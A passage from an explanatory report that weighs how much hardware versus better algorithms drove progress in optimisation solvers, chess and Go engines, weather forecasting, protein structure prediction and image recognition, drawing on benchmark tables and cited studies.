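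The speedup can't be measured on problems the old solvers failed to solve, because nobody knows how long they would have taken. In the 2017 edition of MIPLIB, the old solvers failed on 149 of the 240 problems, and the new solvers solved those 149 in 104 seconds on average. Researchers usually count a failure as if the solver had finished at the time limit. Koch and colleagues show that this gives an average speedup of 37 with a limit of one hour, and 335 with a limit of 24 hours. Hardware's log share would therefore fall from 45% to 34% just because the time limit was longer.

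They report the 149 problems separately for this reason, and that count is probably a better measure of the software's improvement than the factor of 50. Only 14 problems took the old solvers between 2 and 24 hours, so a computer 12 times faster would have brought just those 14 within a two-hour limit.

Some of the gain credited to algorithms depends on hardware. The new solvers could use all eight cores of the i7, while the old integer solvers could use only one, and Koch and colleagues include any benefit from this in the factor of 50. Developers have also tuned recent solvers on the MIPLIB problems, so the solvers do better on these than they would on unfamiliar ones.

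Better algorithms and better hardware also complement each other less than they used to. Chip makers now offer more cores, which help most when there are many branches to examine at once, but better algorithms mainly reduce the number of branches.

### Graphics processors and first-order methods

Hardware changed the choice of algorithm well before solvers used graphics processors. In the 1990s CPLEX and the computer maker SGI built an interior-point solver that was about 40 times faster than IBM's rival product. Bixby attributes a factor of 3 to 4 to newer hardware, 4 to 5 to dividing the work among eight processors, and 3 to 4 to a better way of ordering the equations. The gain from dividing the work depended on both hardware and software. Programmers have had little success in dividing the simplex method in the same way, so interior-point methods became more competitive as chips gained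 more cores.

As of 2020, none of the leading solvers used GPUs, which have thousands of small cores. GPUs work best on dense blocks of numbers, but the tables of numbers in linear programs are almost entirely zeros. Using GPUs required a different kind of algorithm, a first-order method, which takes a huge number of steps that each need very little computation. These methods took too long to reach an accurate answer, so solvers had made little use of them.

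The most successful of them is the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, or PDHG, which came from image processing. It keeps a plan and a price for each limited resource, both tentative. At each step it shifts the plan towards products that earn more than their resources cost at current prices, then raises the price of any resource the plan overuses and lowers the price of any it underuses. In the workshop example, the prices settle at $75 an hour for carpentry and $50 for painting. At those prices, a table and a cabinet each earn exactly what their labour costs.

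These steps need only multiplications and additions, which a GPU can do in parallel. *Using a MIP Solver as a PDHG-Based MIP Heuristic* (2026) reports that a GPU ran PDHG steps on large models about 40 times faster than an eight-core conventional processor (CPU). The algorithm also had to improve, and *H-PDLP* (Lu and Tang, 2026) describes how a solver called PDLP made PDHG practical for linear programs, largely by restarting it at well-chosen moments. PDLP's successor, cuPDLP, ran on GPUs and performed about as well as commercial solvers on standard tests. Gurobi, COPT, Xpress and the free solver HiGHS have since added GPU versions of the method.

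The mathematician Hans Mittelmann, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (2019, updated in March 2026), compares the two kinds of solver on 65 linear programs. These are some of his results, with times averaged so that a few slow problems don't dominate:

| Solver | Processor | Average time (seconds) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPT | Intel CPU | 25.3 | 65 |
| PDLP | Intel CPU | 421 | 50 |
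| COPT, GPU version | Nvidia H100 GPU | 21.2 | 64 |
| cuOpt | Nvidia H100 GPU | 22.4 | 62 |
| cuPDLPx | Nvidia H100 GPU | 41.1 | 61 |

PDLP is 17 times slower than COPT on a CPU, so anyone testing on a CPU would reject it. On an H100, the best GPU solvers are slightly faster than COPT on the CPU, although they solve fewer problems and run on a far more expensive chip. Mittelmann repeated the GPU tests in 2026 on the newer B200, where COPT's average time fell to 15.1 seconds.

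GPU solvers are most promising for very large problems. Mittelmann also tried four of them on twelve linear programs with 6 million to 250 million variables. Between them, they solved eleven, including the largest, which took 41 minutes, but none solved more than eight.

The older methods are still much better when users need accurate answers. *Hybridizing PDHG and Interior-Point Methods* (Rothberg, 2026) compares Gurobi's version of PDHG on an H100 with its interior-point method on a 72-core CPU, using 43 models of modest size from Mittelmann's collection. At the usual loose tolerance, the interior-point method took 16% longer, but its worst error on a typical problem was about 0.00000001, compared with about 0.05 for PDHG. An error of 0.05 could mean scheduling 24.05 hours of work when only 24 are available. With a tolerance 10,000 times tighter, PDHG took three times as long as the interior-point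 method, and its errors were still about 1,000 times larger.

Some linear programs have no solution because their constraints contradict each other, and a solver should be able to prove this. The simplex method and interior-point methods do so routinely. Lu and Tang say this remains difficult for existing GPU solvers based on PDHG, and they designed H-PDLP to address it.

The simplex method is also still used in branch and bound. Each new branch differs from the previous problem by a single limit, so it can start from the old corner and usually needs few further steps. Bixby considers interior-point methods generally impractical for this work, and PDHG's approximate answers don't provide a corner to start from either.

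In March 2026, Mittelmann reported a test on 233 integer programs. Nvidia's cuOpt, running on an H100, found a valid plan for 225 of them, nearly as many as the 227 for a composite of commercial solvers. But it proved that its plan was the best possible for only 57, compared with 180 for the commercial composite and 97 for HiGHS on a CPU.

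## Computer chess and Go

Chess programs, like solvers for integer programs, search a tree of possibilities far too large to examine completely. Estimates of hardware's share of their progress range from about a third to nine tenths, even though comparing programs over time should be easy, because old and new ones can play each other and ratings go back to the 1960s.

### Search, evaluation and ratings

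A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and estimates who is winning in the positions it reaches. For decades, programs evaluated positions with a formula written by experts, which counted the pieces and added points for advantages such as a safe king. Such formulas are often wrong, but searching further ahead corrects many of the errors. For example, a program that only counts pieces will rate capturing a pawn as good unless it searches far enough to find the reply that captures its queen.

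Searching further ahead takes much more computation because the possibilities multiply. If each player always has 10 moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead means examining 10⁴ = 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead means examining 1,000,000. (Chess programmers count each player's turn as a separate move, or ply.) Real positions offer more than 10 moves, but good search methods skip most of them. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites an estimate by David Levy and Monroe Newborn that programs had to run about six times as fast to search one ply deeper. A machine ten times as fast therefore adds log 10 / log 6, or about 1.3 plies, regardless of how fast the old machine was.

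Elo ratings measure players' strength, and only the differences between ratings matter. A player rated d points above an opponent should score on average 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half. That works out to 64% of the possible points for a lead of 100 and 91% for a lead of 400. Garry Kasparov had a rating of about 2,850 when IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997.

In the 1970s Ken Thompson measured how speed affects a chess program's strength by playing versions of his program Belle against each other. According to Grace, each extra ply of search added about 200 rating points between 1,400 and 2,000, and fewer above that. If each ply takes six times as much computation, this works out at about 257 points for every tenfold increase in speed.

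### The historical record

Neil Thompson of MIT and his colleagues got almost the same number from their regression on chess data, which run from Alex Bernstein's program of 1957 to the 2019 world computer championship. They used results against people up to 2006 and games between computers after that, when people were no longer strong enough to test the programs.

Across 31 chess programs, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, and computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings. It accounts for a similar share of the average yearly gain. Computing power grew by 38% a year, and the base-10 logarithm of 1.38 is 0.14, so the fitted line predicts a gain of 0.14 × 242, or about 34 points a year. Ratings actually rose by 37.6 points a year, which leaves less than 4 points a year for all other factors.

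However, Thompson and colleagues measured computing power in chess as positions examined per second, which depends on the program as well as the machine. If a programmer finds a way to evaluate positions twice as fast, the measured computing power doubles, so the 34 points must include some gains from better programming.

### Swapping programs and machines

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, AI researcher Paul Christiano (2021) offered a prize of up to $10,000 for a test that would answer that question. He proposed measuring how much less compute a new program needs to match an old program running on its original hardware, and how much more compute the old program needs to match the new one running on modern hardware. He expected the second ratio to be larger, because programmers design new programs for big computers.

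In 2020, Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8, a free chess program from 2016, would have played at Kasparov's level on a 486 PC from 1994. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) used better data on how fast Stockfish runs on old processors and moved the date to 1997. PCs running the software of their time did not reach that level until about 2006, so by this measure better software was worth roughly ten years of progress.

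The method was to play Stockfish 8 against itself with half the thinking time, then halve the time again, and add up the rating differences. These are Hippke's results, with the gain converted to a tenfold increase in compute:

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 17,100 | 1,903 to 2,439 | 890 |
| 17,100 to 136,500 | 2,439 to 2,977 | 600 |
| 136,500 to 1.1 million | 2,977 to 3,205 | 250 |
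| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3,205 to 3,302 | 80 |

Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating while examining roughly 80,000 positions per move. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, so it took less than half a millisecond to examine 80,000.

The 1997 date is uncertain and may be too late. Hippke lists a 1995 Pentium on which Stockfish 8 examined 6,200 positions a second. At that speed it could examine 1.1 million positions in the roughly three minutes a classical tournament allows per move, enough for a rating of about 3,200 in the table. But Hippke warns that the speeds matched to each year could be wrong by a factor of a few, and ratings from games between computers correspond only loosely to human ones.

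The opposite swap, running an old program on a new machine, proved harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke describes running Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, against a modern Stockfish. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which makes it impossible to measure how much better it was. Hippke then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good PC processors had become eight times faster over that period, but Stockfish 3 needed 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13. Software therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three, so hardware accounted for 38% of the combined gain on a log scale.

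Hippke concluded that compute explains 30% to 50% of the progress. The upper figure comes from dividing the 189 points that Stockfish 3 gained from eight times the compute by the 379 points between the two versions on a public rating list. But that list compares programs on equal hardware, so the 379 points are all due to software. Upgrading both the program and the computer would have gained roughly 379 + 189 = 568 points, a third of them from hardware. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less, and the share might differ in longer ones.

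### Why the estimates disagree

Grace's estimate lies between these two. In her survey of six fields, she found that chess programs had improved by around 50 points a year for four decades and that hardware was responsible for about half of this, though she calls the estimates "very noisy". She cites a rule of thumb that doubling a processor's speed adds 60 points. If speed doubled every two years, hardware would have contributed 30 of the 50 points a year.

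One of Grace's examples shows how easily gains from faster hardware and better algorithms can be confused. At the end of 2008, the top rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list jumped. The association had just moved to much faster computers, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points, but a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, had joined the list at the same time. Grace could tell that both mattered only because two other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, showed a smaller jump.

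The same thing happened more gradually over the whole history of chess. Hardly any of the data come from modern programs on old machines or old programs on modern machines, so the regression's estimate of the effect of computing power includes some of the progress in software.

In Hippke's table, the gain from ten times the compute falls from 890 points to 80 for a single program as compute increases. In the historical record, the gain stays at about 242 points over a hundred-million-fold increase in compute. The most plausible explanation is that when programs began to gain little from faster machines, programmers replaced them with ones that gained more. If so, the straight line that Thompson and colleagues found is partly a result of better software.

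Better search can make extra speed more valuable because it reduces the number of moves a program has to consider. Suppose an old program needs six times the compute to search each extra ply, and a new one needs only three times. The new program can search as deeply as an old one that examines a million positions by examining about 1/200 as many, and as deeply as one that examines a billion by examining about 1/3,000 as many. Its advantage grows with the size of the search, as with the improvements found in textbook algorithms.

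Real programs behave similarly. According to Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of test results from the project's developers, version 14 needs about 6 times as long as version 17 to play equally well when version 17 has 10 seconds for a game plus a tenth of a second per move. When version 17 has six times as long, version 14 needs about 16 times as long as version 17. The second figure is an extrapolation, since the developers tested only up to eight times. If it is right, version 17 gains as much from six times the thinking time as version 14 gains from 16 times.

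However, newer versions gain fewer rating points from extra time. In very fast games, 20% more time added 38 points for version 7 and 25 for version 15. This is probably because stronger programs draw more of their games, which gives one fewer chances to outscore the other.

There is therefore no single correct split for chess. Hippke reached the same conclusion in a later comment, writing that "a fixed percentage is not a good answer" because the shares change with the number of years between the two programs. The swap tests are better evidence than the regression because they change one thing at a time. The regression is most useful for describing how much hardware people used to reach each level of play.

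### Go and Monte Carlo tree search

Go was much harder for computers than chess. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround territory. After each player has made one move, there are about 130,000 possible positions, compared with 400 in chess. Programmers also had no good formula for evaluating a Go position, so searching deeper helped less. In 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go.

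Go programs improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades, according to Grace, but not steadily. In the Ing challenge, which ran until 2000, the best program played strong teenagers with a handicap in its favour. The smallest handicap at which a program had won fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, but at another time it didn't change for three years.

In 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which needs no evaluation formula. The program picks a promising line of play, then finishes the game from there with quick, partly random moves. It adds the result to the totals for each position along the line. When it picks the next line, it favours moves that have won often but also tries moves with few results so far. After thousands of these simulated games, or playouts, it plays the move it has tried most often.

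Monte Carlo tree search made extra hardware more useful for Go. In tests from 2008 that Grace cites, each doubling of the number of playouts added around 100 points, though the gains shrank as playouts increased. That year the developers of the Go program MoGo ran it on supercomputers. Thompson and colleagues found two peaks in the cost of the hardware used for Go, one in 2008, which they attribute mainly to Monte Carlo tree search, and one in 2016 with AlphaGo. Both peaks followed an algorithmic advance, but in a regression on computing power, the extra machines count as a hardware gain.

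### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

AlphaGo, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, combined Monte Carlo tree search with two neural networks, one that suggested moves and one that estimated who was winning. The networks learned first from human games and then from games the program played against itself. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1 in 2016.

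Thompson and colleagues list 1,920 ordinary processors, 280 graphics processors and 48 TPUs (Google's own AI chips) for the match against Lee. They estimate that this hardware had about 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue, with 75 times as many processors, each 100 times better. They say the true figure may be much higher, because a single TPU contains about 65,000 units for multiplying numbers.

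DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, needed far less hardware to play. Published in 2017, it learned only from games against itself. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee, using 4 TPUs instead of 48. AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. In chess it examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish 8, and still won their match.

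DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the practice games that trained AlphaZero, more than a thousand times as many as the finished program used in a match. Counting only the chips used during play therefore shows a large algorithmic gain but leaves out a large increase in compute for training.

Thompson and colleagues applied their regression to 104 results in Go since 1990. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 246 Elo points, nearly the same as in chess, but computing power explained only 49% of the variation. That figure mainly describes how widely individual programs scatter around the fitted line, not hardware's share of the progress, which is about 85% by a rough calculation. Computing power grew by 95% a year, which on the fitted line is worth about 71 points a year, and programs improved by an average of 84 points a year since the 1970s.

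Trained networks also complicate swap experiments. A reader of Christiano's proposal pointed out that KataGo, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero, plays at a strong amateur level on one ordinary processor core with a single playout per move. Older programs can't reach that level even on large computing clusters. But training KataGo's network would have been impractical on the computers of twenty years ago, so a test that runs the finished network on an old machine would show an enormous gain from software that partly depends on newer hardware. Hippke's test avoids most of this problem because Stockfish 8 used no neural network.

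### Chess engines in 2025 and 2026

Stockfish adopted a neural network in August 2020. Most programs like AlphaZero run their networks on graphics processors, but Stockfish's network was small enough to run on an ordinary processor. It was also "efficiently updatable" (NNUE), because a chess move changes only a few squares and the program can recalculate a small part of the network and keep the rest. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports an immediate gain of about 90 points over the handwritten formula.

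The network took longer to evaluate each position, so Stockfish examined about half as many positions per second, according to Copeland in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. By Thompson and colleagues' measure, this would be a halving of computing power, and their line would predict a loss of about 73 points.

Computer Chess Index (2026), a hobbyist's rating list, tests successive versions on the same desktop processor. These are some of its ratings:

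| Stockfish version | Released | Rating in the fastest games | Rating in the slowest games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | November 2016 | 3,032 | 3,309 |
| 11 | January 2020 | 3,158 | 3,440 |
| 12 (first with NNUE) | September 2020 | 3,326 | 3,530 |
| 14 | July 2021 | 3,409 | 3,563 |
| 17 | September 2024 | 3,522 | 3,638 |
| 18 | January 2026 | 3,553 | 3,665 |

On unchanged hardware, Stockfish gained 521 points in the fastest games and 356 in the slowest, or 38 to 56 points a year. That is at least as fast as the 37.6 points a year that Thompson and colleagues found for better programs and better machines combined. Stockfish is only one program, but its gains are hard to reconcile with a software contribution of less than 4 points a year.

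The developers removed the handwritten formula altogether in Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024. They say Stockfish 18, released in 2026, is stronger than any human even on old or cheap computers and can examine more than 500 million positions a second on the most powerful ones. Stockfish 19, released the same year, gained up to 44 more points.

Some of this progress depends on graphics processors, even though Stockfish doesn't use them. Its developers train the network on positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero that usually runs on graphics processors. They used more than 100 billion of these evaluations for version 18 and hundreds of billions for version 19. Because the rating list holds only the playing hardware fixed, the benefit of that computation appears as a gain from software.

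## Weather forecasting and protein structure prediction

Weather forecasts and predictions of protein shapes both improved for decades as computers became more powerful. Then neural networks overtook the older methods within a few years. Neil Thompson's group fitted the same kind of line to these two fields as to chess and Go, which lets us compare the gains expected from more computing power with those from a new method.

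### Forecasting from physics

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each one. It uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate how neighbouring boxes will affect each other over the next few minutes. It then updates every box and repeats the calculation until it reaches the day of the forecast.

Smaller boxes help because a thunderstorm or a mountain valley can fit inside a large one, and the model then has to represent it by a rough average. But halving the width, length and height of every box gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as many boxes, which is the eightfold rise in computation that Thompson and colleagues cite. In many models the time step also has to be halved, which raises the factor to 16, because the calculation can become unstable if air crosses more than one box per step.

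The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the world leader in this kind of model, reduced its grid spacing from 210 km in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. Each halving of the spacing requires 8 times as much computation, so this change alone multiplied the computation by about 12,700. A common goal is a spacing of 1 km with more vertical levels and variables, which would need another 2,000 times as much.

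Forecasters also run each model many times, because small errors in the starting conditions grow quickly. They change the starting conditions slightly for each run and see how far the results spread. This set of runs, called an ensemble, can take 50 to 100 times as much computing as a single run.

Forecasts became much more accurate as computing power grew. At the US weather agency, NOAA, the average error in temperature forecasts three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017. Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a reduction of a third of a degree in this error, and nearly the same reduction for forecasts four to seven days ahead. NOAA's computing power grew by about 50% a year, or roughly eight tenfold increases over those 45 years. In their fitted line, this growth accounts for about 2.6 of the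 2.8 degrees of improvement.

Better hardware explains only part of the improvement in weather forecasts, because forecasters also learned to make better use of observations. A model needs starting values for every box in its grid, and most boxes contain no instrument. Forecasters fill the gaps by data assimilation, in which they take a recent short forecast as a first guess and correct it with new measurements. The result is called an analysis. In 1997 ECMWF adopted 4D-Var, which searches for the starting conditions that lead to the best fit between the model and all the measurements taken over several hours. Such methods also made it easier to use data from satellites, which measure radiation rather than temperature itself.

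The best evidence that better methods of using observations improved forecasts comes from the Southern Hemisphere, which is mostly ocean and has few weather stations. Forecasts there were much worse than in the Northern Hemisphere in the 1980s but had nearly caught up by the early 2000s. The same computers ran the same global models for both hemispheres, so faster machines can't explain why the gap closed. But one of these methods, 4D-Var, has to run the weather model repeatedly to estimate the state of the atmosphere, and it would have been far too slow on the computers of the 1970s.

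### Models trained on past weather

In 2022 and 2023, several groups showed that a neural network could match or beat the best physics models without any equations for the atmosphere. Most of these networks learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the world's weather over many decades. Google DeepMind's models take the state of the atmosphere at two successive moments as input and are trained to predict the next one. To forecast further ahead, they take their own predictions as input. A 15-day forecast takes 60 six-hour steps.

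Training takes little computing power by the standards of AI. DeepMind's GraphCast, from 2023, trained for about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU chips. Even at full capacity, those chips would have performed only about 2 × 10²² FLOP in that time. The largest AI training run as of January 2025 used about 2,000 times that amount.

A trained network takes even less computing to run. The most thoroughly tested example is DeepMind's hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones, which makes a 15-day forecast in about a minute on one TPU. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (*Nature*, August 2026), Alet, Andersson and colleagues put its speed advantage over physics models at several orders of magnitude, though the two kinds of model run on very different machines.

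Some of that speed comes from better algorithms. DeepMind's previous model, GenCast, ran its network repeatedly to refine each step of a forecast. The hurricane model runs its network once per step, which makes it eight times faster even though its network has 24 layers instead of 16 and each layer is 50% wider.

Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its average error in predicting a storm's position five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 335 km for GenCast and 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble, the best physics-based system for this task.

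The result for wind strength was more surprising. Meteorologists had long thought that forecasting a hurricane's strength required a very fine grid around its core, and agencies built specialised regional models for this purpose. DeepMind's model uses data on a 28 km grid, about 100 times coarser, yet its three-day forecasts of wind speed were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of HAFS, NOAA's specialised model. Alet and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favours DeepMind, because they compared the average of an ensemble with a single HAFS run, and averaging cancels some errors. DeepMind says it is still an open question how the model can be so accurate at this resolution.

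Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by September the model's live forecasts of storm tracks in the 2026 season had been more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts and those of every other publicly available model.

Alet and colleagues estimate that the gains in both track and strength equal about ten years of progress with physics models. At NOAA's rate of growth, computing power increased nearly 60-fold in ten years, which gives a very rough compute-equivalent gain for the new method. This figure is probably too low, because the ten years of progress came from better physics and data assimilation as well as bigger computers.

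More computing power still helps the new model. DeepMind now runs ensembles of 1,000 forecasts. Each forecast takes a minute on one TPU, so a single TPU would need about 17 hours for the whole ensemble, and DeepMind divides the work among 256 TPUs. The larger ensembles are better at detecting unlikely disasters. For someone deciding whether to take a precaution that costs a thousandth of the possible loss, 1,000 forecasts made seven days ahead were more useful than 50 made five days ahead.

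### The physics behind the training data

The learned models depend heavily on the physics models they outperform. ECMWF produced ERA5 by running its 2016 physics model within a 4D-Var system, which combined the model's short forecasts with past observations. Where observations were sparse, the archive is largely the physics model's estimate. DeepMind's hurricane model starts each live forecast from an analysis that ECMWF has just produced in much the same way.

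A minute on a TPU is therefore only the computing time for the last stage of the work. The archive and the daily analysis also require supercomputer time, and they depend on decades of research on data assimilation. Similarly, AlphaZero needed few chips to play but thousands to generate its practice games.

Learned models can also inherit the archive's errors. ERA5's grid is too coarse to show a hurricane's strongest winds, and models trained on such data tend to underestimate them. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) describe how persistent this error is in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*. DeepMind dealt with it by also training on records of nearly 5,000 storms that experts had compiled from observations. These records take up about 10 megabytes, compared with 20 terabytes for the atmospheric data, so the improvement came from better data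 with hardly any extra compute. Adding them also improved the predicted tracks, by the equivalent of about six hours of warning at long range.

*WeatherNext 3* describes the successor model that Google released in September 2026, which moves further away from the physics models. In addition to analyses, the new model uses recent satellite data as input and trains on measurements from weather stations.

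Physics models also remain useful for making the forecasts themselves. Hurricane forecasters average the predictions of several models. Adding DeepMind's model to the usual group reduced errors in storm position by 28% on average, but errors in strength by only 6%. At long range, the usual group predicted strength better than DeepMind's model did on its own.

### Protein structure and AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. A computer can't try every shape, since a protein of moderate size might have 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes.

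Since 1994, researchers have tested their prediction programs every two years at a contest called CASP. The organisers give them the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. A common score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100, and about 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory result. The hardest category is free modelling, in which there is no similar known protein to copy from.

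Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute was associated with 6.7 more points in free modelling, and that compute explained 87% of the variation in scores. This is by far the weakest of their results, because they went through about 200 papers and could work out the compute for only five programs. Two of these were DeepMind's AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2, so the 6.7-point figure doesn't describe the older methods alone.

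Until 2016, the best programs typically scored about 40 or less in free modelling. AlphaFold won the category in 2018 with a median score of about 59, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020, with a median of 92.4 across all categories. If each tenfold increase in compute added 6.7 points, the 28-point gain between the two versions would have required about 15,000 times as much compute.

AlphaFold 2 used relatively little computing power. It trained for about 11 days on 128 TPU cores, which at full capacity comes to less than 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. The language model GPT-3, from the same year, took about 40 times as much. The AlphaFold 2 figure covers only the final training run, but the earlier experiments would have to have used an enormous amount of computing to change the conclusion.

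The improvement came mainly from the design of the network and how it used data. Both versions started from the older idea that comparing the same protein across many species gives clues about which parts are close together. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. The first AlphaFold predicted the distances between pairs of amino acids, and a separate procedure then found a shape to fit them. AlphaFold 2 repeatedly revised its comparison of species and its table of pairs, using each to update the other, then produced the positions of the atoms directly. Because one network did the whole job, training could improve every part at once.

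Like the weather models, AlphaFold 2 relied on data that had already taken a lot of work to produce. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had published over half a century, and its training compute does not include the work of determining those structures.

### Protein language models and protein design

Protein language models relied much more on scale. They treat a protein as a sentence and its amino acids as letters, and they learn by predicting hidden letters. This training doesn't require protein structures determined in a laboratory, so the models can learn from billions of sequences.

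Meta's ESM-2, from 2022, came in sizes from 8 million to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the larger versions captured more about protein shapes. ESMFold, which was built on ESM-2, was up to 60 times faster than AlphaFold 2 because it didn't have to look up related proteins, but it was clearly less accurate on the proteins from the 2020 contest. In 2024 the company EvolutionaryScale used about 10²⁴ FLOP to train ESM3, more than 100 times as much as AlphaFold 2. ESM3 also generates new proteins, including a fluorescent one very different from any known in nature.

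Protein models improve predictably as they get larger, at least in computer tests. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes scaling laws for such a model, which are formulas that predict how much it will improve with more data, parameters and compute. OpenAI could therefore try out ideas on small models before training the final one. But OpenAI cautions that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value, because a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

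The latest designs come from models that weren't built for biology at all. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes how its general-purpose models design proteins by reasoning and writing code. The laboratory results below come from *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix):

| Task | Tested | Bound to the target |
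|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| New binding loops for six small antibodies | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Redesigned fragments of five antibody drugs | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The first task is the hardest, because the other two start from proteins that already work. GPT-6.2, a general model, designed the shapes, but specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The 11% success rate compares with 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program from 2023, although rates on different targets are hard to compare. In a computer test of designs built around a given structural feature, 43.7% of those from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion.

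This gives some support to Sutton's view that general methods with enough compute overtake specialised ones. The support would be stronger if the newest model did as well in the laboratory without help from specialised models. AlphaFold 2 fits his view less well, because its designers built much knowledge about proteins into a fairly small network.

### Predicting progress from a compute trend

Someone who extrapolated from protein structure prediction scores in 2016 would have expected slow progress and been badly wrong within four years. Extrapolating from the accuracy of weather forecasts worked for much longer. The difference is partly luck, because neither trend showed when a better method would arrive.

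The trend may not show the change even afterwards. AlphaFold 2 is one of the five points on the protein line, and the line still fits well, so someone who saw only the graph might attribute the higher scores to more compute. More compute couldn't keep raising scores at the same rate for long, because a program that scores 92 has only eight points left to gain. The weather trend can't continue indefinitely either. If NOAA's three-day error kept falling by a third of a degree with each tenfold increase in compute, it would reach zero after nine more such increases, which is impossible in a chaotic atmosphere.

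A compute trend is more reliable for short-term questions about a method already in use, like those NOAA settles with trial runs and OpenAI with small protein models. Over ten or twenty years, a trend is better read as a rough lower estimate, since it leaves out methods nobody has invented yet. Even that estimate assumes that budgets keep growing and that the measure has room to improve.

Weather forecasting and protein structure prediction both had a large public archive of solved examples and an agreed way to score predictions, and by the late 2010s both had access to chips suited to training neural networks. These conditions were visible before the change of method and suggested where a new method might succeed, but not how large the gain would be.

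Learned models make it harder for a weather agency to decide whether to buy a supercomputer for a 1 km grid. If the old trend continued, 2,000 times the computing power would reduce the three-day temperature error by about 1.1 degrees. A learned model might achieve the same reduction much more cheaply, but for now it would probably need a physics model to help prepare its training data and starting conditions.

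## Image recognition and the turn to graphics processors

Image recognition switched to neural networks about a decade before weather forecasting did. The turning point came in 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image recognition contest by a wide margin after training on two graphics cards made for video games. Most of the ideas in AlexNet were more than twenty years old, so the case is a good test of what had been missing.

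### AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of about 15 million photographs from the internet, which its creators paid online workers to label. From 2010, research teams competed each year on a part of it with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong. The winning top-5 error was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the winning entry of 2012, which had an error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. That entry averaged the answers of seven networks, and a single one would have had an error of about 18%.

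AlexNet had 60 million parameters and trained for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, using about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The high-end card in Our World in Data's comparison could perform that many operations in about four hours.

AlexNet was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image so that it can detect the same pattern anywhere. These were its main parts:

| Part | Origin | Purpose |
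|---|---|---|
| Sliding filters | Fukushima's neocognitron, 1980 | Detect a pattern wherever it appears |
| Backpropagation | 1960s, reinvented in the 1970s and 1980s | Works out how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error |
| Both combined | LeCun, 1989 | Lets the network learn its own filters |
| Max pooling | 1990s | Keeps only the strongest response in each small area |
| Rectified linear units | Revived around 2010 | Speed up training |
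| Dropout | 2012 | Switches off random units during training, so the network can't simply memorise images |
| Division of the network between two GPUs | 2012 | Makes room for a network too big for one card's memory |

The newer ideas mostly made a large network practical to train. In a test on small images, a network with rectified units learned six times as fast as one with the older kind. If the same ratio held for AlexNet, training it without rectified units would have taken about a month.

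### Hardware, data or insight

A group at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA had already tested how well old methods would perform on new hardware. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) used ordinary backpropagation to train a plain network without sliding filters. It misread 0.35% of the digits in a standard test, beating the previous record of 0.39%, which was set by a more complicated method.

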